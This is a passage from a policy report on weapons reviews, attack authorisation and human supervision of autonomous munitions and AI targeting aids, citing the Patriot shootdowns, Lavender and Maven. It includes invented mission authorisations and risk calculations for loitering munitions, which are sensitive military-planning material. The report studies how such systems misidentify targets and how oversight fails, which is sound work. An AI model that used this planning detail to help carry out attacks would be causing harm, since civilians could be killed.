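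Most autonomous weapons that pass review will probably be approved with limits on their use. The standard wording for this in Australia's guide is that a weapon is "generally lawful, but with the following employment considerations". Copeland, Liivoja and Sanders give the example of an autonomous incendiary weapon, which reviewers could approve only for use against structures and vehicles with nobody inside.

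The reviewers might permit the loitering munition to operate for thirty minutes over ten square kilometres of open country, provided that someone has surveyed the area within the previous fifteen minutes. The evidence should determine these limits, so if every test lasted half an hour, the reviewers have little basis for approving two days.

States often put such limits in rules of engagement or operating procedures, but a tired staff officer can overlook a line in a manual. Marco Sassòli, an IHL specialist whom Buchan quotes, also mentions changes to a weapon's construction that make certain uses impossible. A munition that physically cannot stay active for more than thirty minutes is safer than one with a written warning against longer flights. Some conditions, such as a recent survey of the area, will still depend on people.

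### Updates and systems that keep learning

Article 36 applies to "new" weapons, and a modified weapon can count as new. Belgium's armed forces review an existing weapon again when a modification alters its function, as one of their officers explained on the ICRC's law and policy blog. An Australian Department of Defence rule requires a legal review before any "materially modified" weapon enters service. British policy covers changes in a system's use as well as its capability, so using the munition in a city for the first time could require another review even if its software had not changed.

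Buchan also looks for a material change. He would not require a new review when engineers make a drone lighter to save fuel, but he would when they modify defensive software so that it pursues an enemy into the enemy's networks.

It is often unclear whether a change to recognition software is material. Engineers may retrain a munition to recognise one additional kind of tank and unintentionally make it worse at rejecting ambulances, yet the update could look minor in the release notes. Only testing can show whether such a change is material, so any change to the functions that select or attack targets should at least lead to new tests. The ICRC says a new review is necessary if a change, including one caused by machine learning, affects those functions.

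Strictly speaking, 299 clean trials are evidence only about the version tested. Developers who release an update every week cannot repeat all those trials in the field. They can run old sensor recordings through the new version, which is much cheaper and will catch many mistakes, but only in situations already recorded. The Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Autonomous Weapons at the Tactical Edge* observes that the pace of innovation at the front in Ukraine already strains American policies on weapons reviews. Reviewers could approve some kinds of update in advance, with a fixed set of tests for each, and keep full reviews for other changes and for updates that fail the tests.

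Copeland, Liivoja and Sanders want reviews to continue throughout a weapon's life, and Australia plans to do this for autonomous weapons. Buchan thinks Article 36 requires a new review only after a material change. These positions may differ fairly little in practice, because a state can hardly notice that a weapon's behaviour has changed unless somebody monitors it in service. Copeland proposes such monitoring for the last of his review stages.

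A system that keeps learning after activation is a much harder case, and the one in which the ICRC considered the link between intent and outcome effectively severed. The system may improve on average, but the user does not know how it differs from the version the reviewers tested. If every change to target selection requires another review, reviewers would have to review this system during its mission.

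The reasonable decision is to refuse such a system, or to approve it only with learning switched off for the functions that select and attack targets. Armed forces could still collect data during missions, use them to retrain the system at base, and test the result like any other update before anyone relies on it. Learning that only helps the munition save battery power is less worrying, provided it cannot affect where or how long the munition searches.

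### Do decision-support systems need a review?

A decision-support system is not a weapon in the usual sense, but it may still be a "means of warfare". Lawyers commonly define the term as equipment that is not itself a weapon but directly affects a force's offensive capability.

Buchan applies the definition to three systems that Israel has used in Gaza. Lavender marks people as suspected members of armed groups, Gospel proposes buildings and other structures as targets, and Where's Daddy? tracks people to their homes. He counts all three as means of warfare because they help operators find targets, even though people make the final decisions. Software that only maps terrain or helps a ship navigate would not count.

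*The LLM Mirage* (2026) similarly considers target-recognition software a means of warfare, whether it runs in a missile, a drone or a data centre. A post on the ICRC's law and policy blog (2022) goes further, proposing that states review "technologies of warfare" generally, because technologies that are not weapons can affect military capabilities just as much.

The protocol does not define its terms, and states do not all review the same things. According to Buchan, the United States reviews only weapons and weapon systems, so a separate targeting program might fall outside its reviews. Goussac and Liivoja advise states to ask whether international law regulates what the system does, rather than be too legalistic about the category. This seems the better approach for the ethical test too, because a program that decides which hundred names an officer will see affects whom the officer intends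 to kill, regardless of its legal category.

Reviewers can also attach conditions to these systems. Where's Daddy? tracks people to places where their families and neighbours are likely to be. Buchan argues that reviewers must warn commanders of the risk of excessive civilian harm and require a careful estimate of that harm before any strike. They should also recommend precautions, such as waiting until fewer civilians are present or choosing a less destructive munition. The trials should include the analysts who will use the software, because an error rate for the software alone does not show how many of its mistakes people will catch.

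### Can a legal review include an ethical test?

One objection is that Article 36 concerns legality, and Buchan says it does not require an ethical review. A munition might pass every legal check even if its user has no particular reason for a strike, and a lawyer who rejected it on that ground would be going beyond Article 36.

Article 36 requires states to review weapons against "this Protocol", whose first article contains the Martens Clause. If the clause is binding in its own right, as some lawyers think, reviewers would have to test weapons directly against standards of humanity and public conscience. Buchan acknowledges that this would greatly constrain weapons that target people autonomously, but he finds that state practice does not support that reading, and he regards the clause as an aid to interpreting other rules. The United States said in 2015 that the clause "is not a rule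 of international law that prohibits any particular weapon".

Even if the stronger reading were correct, it would not help reviewers much. They would have to decide what public conscience requires of a munition that searches for thirty minutes, and whether the answer changes at three hours. The ICRC treats opinion polls as a possible marker of public conscience and reports that they suggest general opposition to autonomous weapons, but polls do not provide limits on search time. On the weaker reading, the clause might lead a reviewer to interpret an unclear rule more protectively, but it could not create a requirement that users have a reason for each strike.

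National policy is a more promising route. The last traditional step already lets a state add its own restrictions, and Copeland would let the functional review consider national policy on ethical risk and human control. A defence ministry could adopt the ICRC's test as policy and give its reviewers the checklist from earlier in this report. It could also set maximum times and areas, which no treaty currently does.

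The legal findings would carry more force than the ethical ones, however. Goussac and Liivoja explain that a finding of illegality should override any advice in favour of using the system. If the system is found lawful, the deciding official may consider ethical and policy advice or disregard it. A government can also change its policy much more easily than a treaty, as the current revision of the Pentagon's directive shows.

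A new treaty could remove much of the difficulty. In a paper for the UN talks, the campaign group Article 36 (2017), which shares its name with the provision, suggested that stronger national reviews could help implement a future legal duty to ensure adequate human control. Reviewers must already consider every international rule that binds their state, so they would have to apply such a duty as soon as it came into force. Buchan adds that a change in a state's legal obligations requires a new review, so weapons already in service would have to be reviewed too.

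### Secrecy and the small number of known reviews

Outsiders can rarely tell how well states conduct these reviews. Governments usually hold them in secret and classify the results, because a list of the conditions in which a munition fails would help an enemy. Buchan notes that secrecy also leads to uneven standards and to doubts about whether some states hold reviews at all.

*Keeping up with conflict*, published in The Strategist in 2019, reported that fewer than 20 countries were known to review new weapons. That figure is old, and some states may conduct reviews without disclosing them, but it is far below the more than 170 parties to Additional Protocol I. *Developing an approach to the legal review of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Sanders and Copeland, 2020) also pointed to the lack of standard review methods.

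More recent evidence suggests slow progress among a fairly small group. Experts from eight states, including Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States, met in Sydney in April 2024 to compare their practice. *Advancing the Legal Review of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Wolf, Sanders, Liivoja and colleagues, 2024), the report of that meeting, still called the practice of reviewing weapons "far from universal". *Progressing the Legal Review of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025) summarises another meeting, held in Geneva in March 2025, where governments presented their national procedures. Later that year Goussac and Liivoja, who were preparing a guide to good practice with several colleagues, described the public evidence of state practice as relatively limited.

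Goussac and Liivoja point out that states can be open about how they review weapons without revealing what they found. A government could publish its rules for reviewing weapons again after updates, the environments in which it requires tests, and the error rate testers must rule out. An enemy would learn little from a statement that each autonomous munition must complete 299 clean trials in every type of terrain where commanders may use it. Other governments would learn how much evidence supports an approval, and could ask why a state that publishes no such figure is satisfied with less.

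## Planning and approving an attack

After a weapons review, a commander has a munition and a list of conditions for using it. Several people then usually share the decision about whether to use it at a particular place and time.

### From the commander's objective to activation

US joint doctrine describes targeting as a cycle of six phases, and NATO's version is nearly the same. The commander sets objectives, staff develop targets and compare the available weapons, the commander decides and assigns forces, and the assigned unit plans and carries out the mission. Analysts then assess the results for the next round. For a loitering munition, the steps up to activation might look like this:

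| Step | What people decide | What happens to the intent |
|---|---|---|
| Commander's objective | Enemy armour must not cross the river tonight | The commander sets it in general terms |
| Target development | The battalion forming up north of the valley matters most | Staff narrow it to a particular force and place |
| Choice of weapon | A loitering munition suits the task better than artillery | Staff turn it into a target profile and settings |
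| Mission approval | The munition may search this area between these times | The commander checks that the settings still serve the objective |
| Activation | The situation is still as the plan describes it | The operator hands the rest to the software |

The intent can lose most of its content at the third step. "Stop the battalion before it reaches the river" becomes "strike any object with this shape and heat signature", a target profile that leaves out the battalion, the river and the timing. Planners have to restore what is missing by limiting the area and time of the attack or adding conditions for calling it off.

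Governments also set limits before the cycle starts. According to *Meaningful Human Command*, Australia separates the decision to deploy a weapon, which needs government approval, from the later decision to employ it. The later decision covers targeting permissions, operating limits and rules of engagement.

When US forces attack a fleeting target during a mission, they find it, fix its position, track it, choose how to attack, engage it and assess the result. With a remotely piloted drone, people take part in each step and can stop the attack between any two steps. An autonomous munition goes from finding a target to engaging it without human involvement, so people have to make the judgements for those steps before they activate it.

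Boulanin and colleagues found that armed forces typically let weapons attack on their own only when this sequence is too fast for people, as when a missile is approaching. An attack on tanks often leaves more time, so a commander should be able to explain why software rather than a person needs to pick the tank. Enemy jamming that makes remote control impossible would be a good reason.

### Judging every possible strike

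The ICRC argues that the law requires users, before activating the weapon, to judge every strike it could make, anywhere in its area and at any time while it is active. The ICRC adds that users can do this only under strict limits.

An invented example shows why the limits matter. Suppose planners divide the search area into squares of one square kilometre and the mission into half-hour periods. For each square in each period, they consider three things the munition might strike: an attacking tank, a withdrawing tank and a civilian excavator. A half-hour mission over 4 square kilometres gives 12 cases, which a small staff can discuss one by one, but a two-day mission over 100 square kilometres gives 28,800.

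Planners can group similar cases, so the large number of cases is less of a problem in an empty desert, where most squares look the same at noon and at midnight. Grouping would help less in a province with markets, main roads and a moving front line, where few cases would be alike.

For each case or group, the user has to ask whether the object would be a military objective at that moment, whether the expected civilian harm would be excessive, and whether any feasible precaution would reduce it. The ICRC gives two examples of users who fail this duty. One activates a weapon against troop carriers where civilian vehicles could reasonably be expected to trigger it. The other activates the weapon without knowing what else could trigger it there. Both attacks would be indiscriminate, and the ICRC compares using a weapon whose effects the user cannot anticipate to "blind firing".

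Users also need to know how the sensors work. Someone planning an attack with a guided bomb has to know whether it follows a laser or a satellite signal, because smoke can block a laser and false satellite signals can send the bomb off course. Similarly, the user of an autonomous munition has to know how darkness, rain or decoys affect what it recognises.

The ICRC asks users to allow for changes that are relevant and reasonably foreseeable, and its proposed treaty rule would require them to be "reasonably satisfied" that an attack will not be indiscriminate. It does not ask them to make sure that every possible strike will be lawful. Taken literally, that duty would rule out almost any weapon, since any missile can malfunction.

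### Is foresight at launch enough?

Some governments and lawyers would ask less of the user after launch. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac, 2021), a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), traces the disagreement to two views of what the law does. One view is that the law regulates effects, so armed forces may combine people and machines in any way that has lawful effects. The other is that the law also requires people to make certain judgements themselves.

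People who take the first view point out that the law requires only feasible precautions, so a user who makes reasonable checks, foresees lawful effects and launches has done enough. They also argue that if the law required supervision until impact, "fire and forget" missiles, which nobody can recall, might be unlawful, although armed forces have long used them. The United States added in 2019 that the "mere activation" of a weapon might not be an attack.

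The missiles are a good argument against requiring a radio link for every weapon. But most of them fly for minutes towards a target that a person has chosen, so accepting them is little reason to accept a munition that searches for two days. Anyone who sends such a munition to search beside a main road can foresee that civilian traffic will pass. If some of that traffic resembles the target, the user should reject the mission on either view.

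The views differ more clearly over small risks. Suppose a user thinks there is a 2% chance that the munition will strike a civilian truck. Someone who looks only at expected effects might weigh that risk against the value of the whole mission. This is harder to justify under the ICRC's wording, because the strike on the truck would itself have to be lawful. However, the ICRC does not say how unlikely a mistaken strike must be before a user may disregard it.

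They also differ over what the user must do after launch. The ICRC says that instructions issued in advance are not enough, because users must keep doing everything feasible to cancel an attack that turns out to be unlawful. Cancelling may not be feasible if the weapon cannot be recalled, but the ICRC says that using an autonomous weapon does not excuse the user from precautions that another weapon would have allowed. If a remotely controlled munition could do the same job and let someone intervene, the commander may have to choose it. This seems right, because otherwise a force could avoid the duty to cancel attacks by buying weapons that nobody can stop.

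Foresight at launch can therefore be enough if the facts behind it are likely to hold until the strike. Many governments seem to accept a similar view. According to Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac, the chair of the UN expert group noted in 2020 that human judgement had to be reasonably close in time to an attack to remain valid. However, the ethical test requires a reason for the particular strike, which neither legal view does.

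### The limits and what they cost

The ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) repeats the call for limits on targets, area, duration, situations and scale. Boulanin and colleagues sort such measures into controls on the weapon, on its environment, and on how people interact with it. Each has a military drawback, because the main attractions of autonomy are speed and the ability to keep working when remote control fails.

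#### Controls on the weapon

An object is a military objective only if it contributes effectively to the enemy's military action and destroying it offers a definite advantage in the circumstances at the time. A tank nearly always meets the first condition. A bus carrying soldiers meets it only until they get off, and a target profile based on the bus's shape cannot detect whether they have. In case of doubt, Additional Protocol I requires attackers to presume that the bus is civilian. Restricting autonomous weapons to tanks and similar targets would put a force at a disadvantage against an enemy who travels in buses and pickup trucks, because soldiers would have to choose each vehicle themselves, often over a radio link that the enemy can jam.

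A smaller area is easier to inspect before activation and contains fewer kinds of surroundings. Drawing a "kill box" on a map does not make a farmer inside it a combatant, although some states presume that anyone or anything in certain areas of heavy fighting is a lawful target. Targets can leave a small area quickly. A column moving at 30 kilometres per hour crosses a four-kilometre box in eight minutes, so the attacker needs good intelligence about where the column will be, and scouts may have to take risks to get it.

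Time limits on weapons date back to at least 1907, when states agreed that certain naval mines had to become harmless once their users lost control of them. With a limit of thirty minutes, covering a valley for 48 hours would take 96 activations, and many more munitions if each can fly only once. This makes a lasting ambush impractical, but each activation gives people a chance to notice that the enemy battalion has withdrawn.

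Limiting the number of strikes keeps one mistake from happening over and over. The ICRC points to a precedent in the Convention on Cluster Munitions, which exempts weapons with no more than nine explosive submunitions if each submunition is built to find and attack a single object and they meet other conditions. For autonomous weapons, the limit should apply to the whole mission, because a commander could otherwise get around it by launching fifty munitions with one warhead each. A mission-wide limit may force the attacker to stop with half an armoured column still moving and ask for a new approval while it escapes.

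#### Controls on the environment

The ICRC would allow autonomous weapons only where no civilians or civilian objects are present. This is stricter than the ordinary rule on proportionality because the user cannot know where a strike will happen, and so cannot estimate how many people will be near it.

Forces can sometimes keep civilians out of the area of an attack. At sea they can declare an exclusion zone and warn ships by radio, and on land they can use barriers and signs. Boulanin and colleagues stress that these measures do not replace the user's legal judgement, and civilians who ignore a warning keep their protection. Warnings also deprive the attacker of surprise. A strict rule on excluding civilians would keep autonomous weapons out of most towns, even when enemy armour is there.

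#### Controls on the interaction with people

A mission needs conditions for cancelling it, someone who can notice when they are met, and a way to stop the weapon. An operator can see and act on a specific condition such as "cancel if the column turns north", but "cancel if the situation changes" gives little help.

The drawback is that the weapon depends on a radio link. An enemy may jam the signals or use them to locate the operator. If the munition breaks off whenever it loses the link, the enemy can stop the attack by jamming, but if it continues, nobody can cancel the attack. Boulanin and colleagues advise planning for jamming by adding other controls, such as narrower target types and fail-safe mechanisms. The next section covers the separate problem of how well people use their power to intervene.

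When one kind of control is weak, planners can partly make up for it with another. For example, a weapon may be acceptable without a communications link if it spends only a few minutes over an area that someone has just surveyed. But shorter missions and exclusion zones cannot make up for the lack of a reason to attack.

### A mission authorisation

The document below is an invented authorisation for the loitering munition from the earlier sections. It follows the conditions set in the weapons review, including the requirement for a survey no more than fifteen minutes old.

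| Entry | Authorisation |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Stop the armoured attack through the valley before it reaches the river crossing |
| Why now | At 20:40 a drone saw the column forming up; our troops cannot defend the crossing before midnight |
| Weapon | One loitering munition with one warhead, running the software version that passed review |
| Permitted targets | Tanks and tracked armoured troop carriers of the listed types; no trucks, buses, cars or people on foot |
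| Area | A box of 4 by 2.5 kilometres on the valley floor, except within 300 metres of the farmhouse |
| Time | Active from 21:15 to 21:45, then makes itself harmless and lands |
| Civilians and lookalikes | A survey that ended at 21:05 found none; repeat it if activation slips past 21:20 |
| Expected harm | Death or injury of the vehicle's crew; no foreseeable civilian harm |
| Strikes | One; any further munition needs a new authorisation |
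| Latest strike | At 21:45 a tank in the box would still threaten the crossing, unless the attack had already failed |
| Cancel if | The column stops or turns back, crews leave their vehicles, or a civilian or friendly vehicle enters the box |
| Supervision | The operator watches by drone; after a match the munition circles for 30 seconds, then dives for 10 |
| Stopping it | A stop command takes up to 20 seconds to work, so the operator has 20 seconds after a match to send it |
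| If the link fails | The munition breaks off and makes itself harmless |
| Approval | The commander, legal adviser and operator sign after the operator has explained the mission back to the commander |

Human intent stays connected to the consequences in this case. The commander does not know which tank the munition will strike, but has the same good reason to strike any tank that advances through the box in that half hour, and the operator knows what would make that reason no longer apply. "Why now" is probably the most useful entry on the form, because a staff officer cannot honestly copy it from the previous night's form.

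### Three variations

The same form gives very different answers for other missions:

| Entry | Ship's missile defence | Trucks near a town | Armed people on a hillside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Protect the ship | Stop enemy supplies | Hold a ridge overnight |
| Permitted targets | Fast objects on course for the ship | A truck model that enemy soldiers have taken over | People carrying an object shaped like a rifle |
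| Area and time | A few kilometres around the ship while the threat lasts | Ten square kilometres for thirty minutes | One hillside from dusk to dawn |
| Civilians | Radio warnings keep aircraft and vessels away | Residents drive the same trucks | None known, but a village lies over the ridge |
| Strikes | As many as the incoming missiles require | One | Until the ammunition runs out |
| Cancel if | A civil aircraft or vessel approaches | A civilian truck enters | Someone surrenders or is wounded |

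For the ship, human intent remains connected to the consequences even though the system may stay active for hours and fire many times, because matching the target profile is almost enough reason to strike. Any missile flying towards the ship threatens the crew, and the missile carries no people. Sailors cannot judge each missile in a large salvo, so Boulanin and colleagues want stricter limits on the system's settings and surroundings to compensate. If the captain leaves the system on automatic beside a busy airport, those limits no longer work and the connection may fail.

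It fails for the trucks, even though the area and time are the same as in the valley. If a civilian truck passes every five minutes, about three will have arrived since a survey taken fifteen minutes ago, and six more will arrive during the mission. The operator would have to cancel almost at once. The ICRC's example of the troop carriers suggests that this attack would also be indiscriminate. The deciding fact is that soldiers and residents use the same trucks, which matters more than the distance to the town.

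A ten-minute search for tanks on a nearby closed road might still be acceptable if the commander had considered who could be close to the explosion. The commander could also have an operator pick out an enemy truck on live video, but then the munition would no longer choose its own target.

The authorisation is most clearly inadequate for the weapon aimed at people. Article 36's *Targeting people* (2019) argues that detecting a firearm, even together with data on clothing, gestures, height and location, is not enough to make the person holding it a valid target. Someone who takes rifles from a military base may be stealing them to sell or to help the enemy, and only helping the enemy would count as taking part in hostilities. According to Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac, some states consider it legitimate to use physical and behavioural markers to help identify combatants. Using these markers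 may be defensible when a person weighs them with other evidence, but this authorisation relies on the markers alone.

The problem would remain even if civilians were removed. The ICRC points out that a soldier who is putting down a rifle and one who is about to fire it could look alike to a sensor. Some states take a white flag as surrender, and others as a request to talk. To apply the conditions for cancelling the attack, an operator would have to watch everyone on the hillside all night and react within seconds. An operator who could do that could also decide on each shot, so there would be little need for the weapon to be autonomous.

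### Directives recorded in advance

These authorisations depend on someone having time to think shortly before the mission. In *Meaningful Human Command*, S. Kate Devitt, a philosopher and cognitive scientist, considers missions where people do not have that time. Her examples are cyber defences that act faster than anyone can follow, underwater vehicles that do almost nothing for long periods, and swarms with too many members to supervise. She proposes that commanders set out beforehand, in an "advance control directive", what such a system may do while it is out of contact.

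The commander would prepare the directive with lawyers, engineers and experienced operators. They would simulate missions, slowing down fast ones and speeding up slow ones until people could follow each decision. The directive would describe the system, the conditions it needs, the permitted missions, the commander's goals and attitude to risk, and who is responsible for what. It would also require records for a later review. Devitt argues that a justified weapon should have such a directive, but does not argue that any particular weapon is acceptable.

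Devitt's model is the advance care directive, in which patients record what treatment they would want if they could no longer decide. Such a document has more weight if the patient understood the options and discussed them repeatedly with experts. Devitt applies the same standard to commanders, who cannot properly take responsibility for a military directive if they received only part of the relevant information. This standard is a useful check when a manufacturer has kept a system's failed trials secret.

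The comparison also shows the main weakness. Devitt reports extensive evidence that advance care directives often fail to improve the outcomes that matter, because patients' conditions change quickly and few people can foresee the choices that will arise. She warns planners to take this seriously, and mentions the battle of Goose Green in the Falklands War, where a detailed phased plan nearly led the British forces to disaster.

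She replies that autonomous systems, unlike people, can be confined to a small set of functions and will not reconsider the agreement. That helps if the worry is disobedience, but if a munition follows its directive perfectly after the situation has changed, its reliability makes matters worse. A doctor or relative can ask what the patient would have wanted in circumstances the document did not cover, but a munition out of contact cannot receive new guidance.

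Directives are probably more useful for forbidding attacks than for permitting them. Under Devitt's scheme, the system would compare what its sensors detect with the conditions in the directive. Planners could require it to hold fire whenever the two differ by more than a set amount. This check would detect an unexpected crowd or a failed sensor, but it would miss a ceasefire, new orders or the withdrawal of an enemy unit whose tanks look the same as before.

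Slower weapons might reduce the need for such directives. Emily Defina, a legal adviser at the ICRC, suggests in Grounded Curiosity's *Operationalising human control* that autonomous systems may need to work at human speed. That would be a poor choice for a ship under missile attack, where the crew's survival depends on a few seconds, but waiting another minute may do little harm in a search for tanks.

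A commander could combine the directive, written weeks earlier, with the one-page authorisation. The directive would contain the technical limits and the lessons from simulation. The authorisation would add the purpose of that night's attack, the latest survey and an expiry time. If the link then failed, the munition could keep searching only until that time, however well the directive covered the rest of the mission.

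## Supervising weapons and approving machine recommendations

The operator in the valley mission watches the munition by drone and has 20 seconds after a match to send a stop command. In other systems, software proposes targets and a person approves each one before anybody fires. Both arrangements let a human prevent a mistake. But that person mostly sees what the machine displays and must decide within the time the system allows, so their contribution is easy to overestimate.

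### What a supervisor needs: the Patriot shootdowns

A supervisor needs enough time to react, information beyond the weapon's own reading, a working communication link and the authority to stop the attack. In 2003, crews of the US Army's Patriot air defence system lacked several of these and shot down two friendly aircraft.

Late on 22 March 2003, in the first days of the Iraq war, a Patriot missile destroyed a British Tornado jet descending towards its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) reports that Patriot's computer had classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The computer's criteria covered the many such missiles available worldwide, not just the known threat from Iraq, and the descending Tornado fitted them. The battery queried the aircraft's identification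 transponder and got no reply, most likely because of a power failure that the cockpit did not display.

The battery's crew had about one minute to decide. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. But the Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and had given them little practice in spotting false alarms. They also had few other sources of information. Their communications equipment was still in transit from the United States, so they could reach headquarters only by radio relay through a nearby battery. US Central Command found that the crew had followed the rules and had not been negligent, and nobody was disciplined (American Forces Press Service, 2004).

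Hawley (2017), in *Patriot Wars*, recounts that before the second shootdown, units had switched their launchers to standby to prevent another mistake. The system could then stay in automatic mode without firing until someone made a launcher ready. Later, radar interference produced a false ballistic missile track, and the tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." The director meant only to prepare the launchers, but the battalion's batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor found no ballistic missile, locked on to a US Navy F-18 instead, and killed the pilot.

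A human gave the last command before that launch but did not intend to launch a missile. An Army board recommended reprimanding the director for failing to abort the missile in flight. Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, thought the board's recommendation relied on hindsight, because the crews in both cases had done what the Army trained them to do.

US Patriot units carried out eleven engagements in that war. Nine hit ballistic missiles and two (18%) hit friendly aircraft. Hawley's *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (2007) traces the failures to decisions that designers, trainers and commanders had made years before. Operational tests had shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified aircraft, but developers did not fully fix the problem and operator training did not cover it. Ding's *Machine Failing* (2024) likewise emphasizes flaws in acquisition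 and software development. If they are right, putting another person at the console would not have helped much.

Supervisors can also make the mistake of overriding a machine that is correct. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports that when the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, its combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian and the crew overrode it. A supervisor therefore has to know when to trust the machine as well as when to stop it.

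Each of these needs has a sign that commanders can look for before anyone is killed:

| What the supervisor needs | What went wrong with Patriot | Visible sign of trouble | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | A minute to decide, and training to fire early | Stop commands in exercises arrive too late | Make the weapon wait or circle before it attacks, where the threat allows |
| Information | Over-broad criteria and no wide view of the airspace | The supervisor can only repeat the system's label | Provide a second source, such as another sensor or air traffic data |
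| A link | Communications equipment still in transit | Long gaps in contact | Break off, or set much tighter limits, when contact is lost |
| Authority, and controls they understand | An order to get ready caused a launch | Operators wrongly predict what a command will do | Show the effect of a command before it takes effect, and back people who stop a strike |

Waiting is not always possible, and Hawley accepts that a mass ballistic missile attack can require nearly autonomous operation. But he objects to using the same mode against ordinary air traffic, where mistaken identity is much more likely.

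### How much a good supervisor reduces the risk

Even a supervisor who has everything they need will miss some errors. In the largest mission of the earlier worked example, a 48-hour search over 100 square kilometres, the expected number of wrong matches is 4.8 and the chance of at least one is 99.2%. If a supervisor stops 80% of wrong matches, the expected number missed falls to 4.8 × 0.2, or 0.96. The chance of missing at least one is then 1 − e^(−0.96), or 62%.

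| Mission | Chance of a wrong match, no supervisor | Chance of an uncaught one, supervisor stops 80% | Share the supervisor must stop to reach 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 square km, 10 minutes | 0.07% | 0.01% | None |
| 4 square km, 48 hours | 17.5% | 3.8% | 95% |
| 100 square km, 48 hours | 99.2% | 62% | 99.8% |

These figures also assume that nothing ends the mission early. Stopping 80% of errors has the same effect as cutting the munition's false-match rate from 5% to 1%, which is a large improvement but far from enough for the largest mission. Planners should not enlarge a mission just because someone will be supervising it.

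The 80% has to be an average over the whole mission, including nights and shift changes. If jamming cuts the link a quarter of the time, the same supervisor stops only 60% of wrong matches overall, and the chance that at least one goes uncaught rises to 85%.

Maintaining even 80% would be hard because a wrong match would occur only about once every ten hours. After the Patriot shootdowns, the general in charge of the Army's air defence centre described the problem as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley thinks it is unrealistic to expect people to stay highly alert for that long while nothing unusual happens.

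Commanders can measure the share of errors a supervisor catches by inserting false targets into exercises at unpredictable times, preferably late in a shift. They should also count how many strikes on genuine targets the supervisor stops, because someone who vetoes every strike would catch all the errors. If the share of errors caught is too low, commanders can shorten the shifts or, more effectively, the mission.

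### Approving recommended targets

When software recommends targets, a person formally chooses each one, but that choice may add little if the person has no time to examine the evidence or sees only the evidence that led to the recommendation.

#### Lavender

The best-known dispute concerns Lavender, software that marks people in Gaza as suspected members of armed groups. Abraham's investigation for +972 Magazine and Local Call, *Lavender* (2024), reported that the Israeli army had marked tens of thousands of people with little human oversight. According to Common Dreams, Abraham spoke to six Israeli intelligence officers with first-hand experience of using AI to generate targets.

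According to the extract in Longreads' *Lavender* (2024), the army gave officers sweeping approval early in the war to adopt the machine's lists without thoroughly checking why it had chosen somebody or examining the raw intelligence. One officer said that people often served only as a "rubber stamp" and normally spent about "20 seconds" on each target, just to make sure the person was male.

The Israeli military rejected this account in a statement The Guardian published the same day. The military denied using artificial intelligence to identify militants or predict who was one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of people its forces could attack. It also said analysts had to examine targets independently and verify that they met the legal definitions.

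Kahn and colleagues also think the early reports that decisions took seconds were probably wrong. Drawing on later reporting in The Washington Post, they attribute how the army used Lavender to the confidence levels commanders accepted. Outsiders cannot settle this without the approval records.

The accounts differ over where people exercised judgement. An officer who spent 20 seconds on each name could approve 180 in an hour, and it would be hard to call any of those approvals the officer's own decision. A commander who sets a confidence level makes a real decision, but it covers everyone above the threshold, much as a target profile covers every vehicle of a certain shape. Only something like the independent examination the military describes would connect a person's intent to a particular attack.

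#### Maven in the war with Iran

The largest well-documented use so far is by the United States in its 2026 war with Iran. The American Maven Smart System combines data from satellites, drones, radars and intelligence reports to identify potential targets. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that US and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war and 13,000 within a month. Maven supported almost all of 13,500 American strikes, according to *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (Hudson, 2026).

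A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds, but each approval may have taken longer, because staff work in parallel and may have prepared many of the targets beforehand. Twenty people each working a twelve-hour shift on that day's targets would have had about 14 minutes for each one, and a hundred people would have had 72 minutes. The pace of strikes is therefore a reason to ask for the approval times, which would be much better evidence. At a hearing in Washington in September, critics warned that AI targeting may outrun people's ability to authenticate targets, as Oliverio (2026) reported in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*.

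A strike on a primary school in Minab, Iran, has become the test case for human approval of machine recommendations. A UN mission reported 157 deaths and found grounds to believe that the American airstrike was a war crime. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) relays a Bloomberg report that the Pentagon's AI system Maven had recommended the site. Retired general David Petraeus said he believed a human had made the final decision, but the Pentagon had not published its inquiry by late October.

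Even if Petraeus is right, what that person could see matters more. An approver with a recent image of the building and time to study it could have stopped the strike, but one who saw only the recommendation and the data behind it could have done little more than agree.

Speed can also lead forces to order strikes with less thought about their purpose. Steven Feldstein, a former American official now at the Carnegie Endowment, told O'Connor that forces use these systems mainly to generate as many potential high-value targets as possible. The systems do not assess whether more strikes will bring victory. An approver might correctly confirm that a building is a military depot when no one has considered what destroying it would achieve.

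It is also unclear whether such software has spared civilians. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an Airwars investigation with The Intercept, found that civilian harm increased when the United States introduced early military AI in Somalia, and found no evidence that the technology had reduced it. The software may not have caused the increase, since other things may have changed too.

#### What approval records can reveal

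An approval is suspicious if it takes less time than opening and reading the evidence would. A low rejection rate is harder to interpret, because it might mean either that the recommendations are excellent or that nobody is checking them. Testers can interpret it better if they know how often the recommendations are wrong. If one recommendation in ten is wrong and an approver rejects one in a hundred, the approver is missing at least nine out of ten errors.

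The obvious remedy is to limit how many targets a person may approve in a shift. A commander could also have approvers record their own assessment of the raw evidence before seeing the recommendation, and state in a sentence why the strike is needed now. These steps give up some of the speed that made the software attractive.

### What experiments show about people and machine advice

Researchers distinguish automation bias, which is relying on a machine more than its performance justifies, from algorithm aversion, which is rejecting its advice without good reason.

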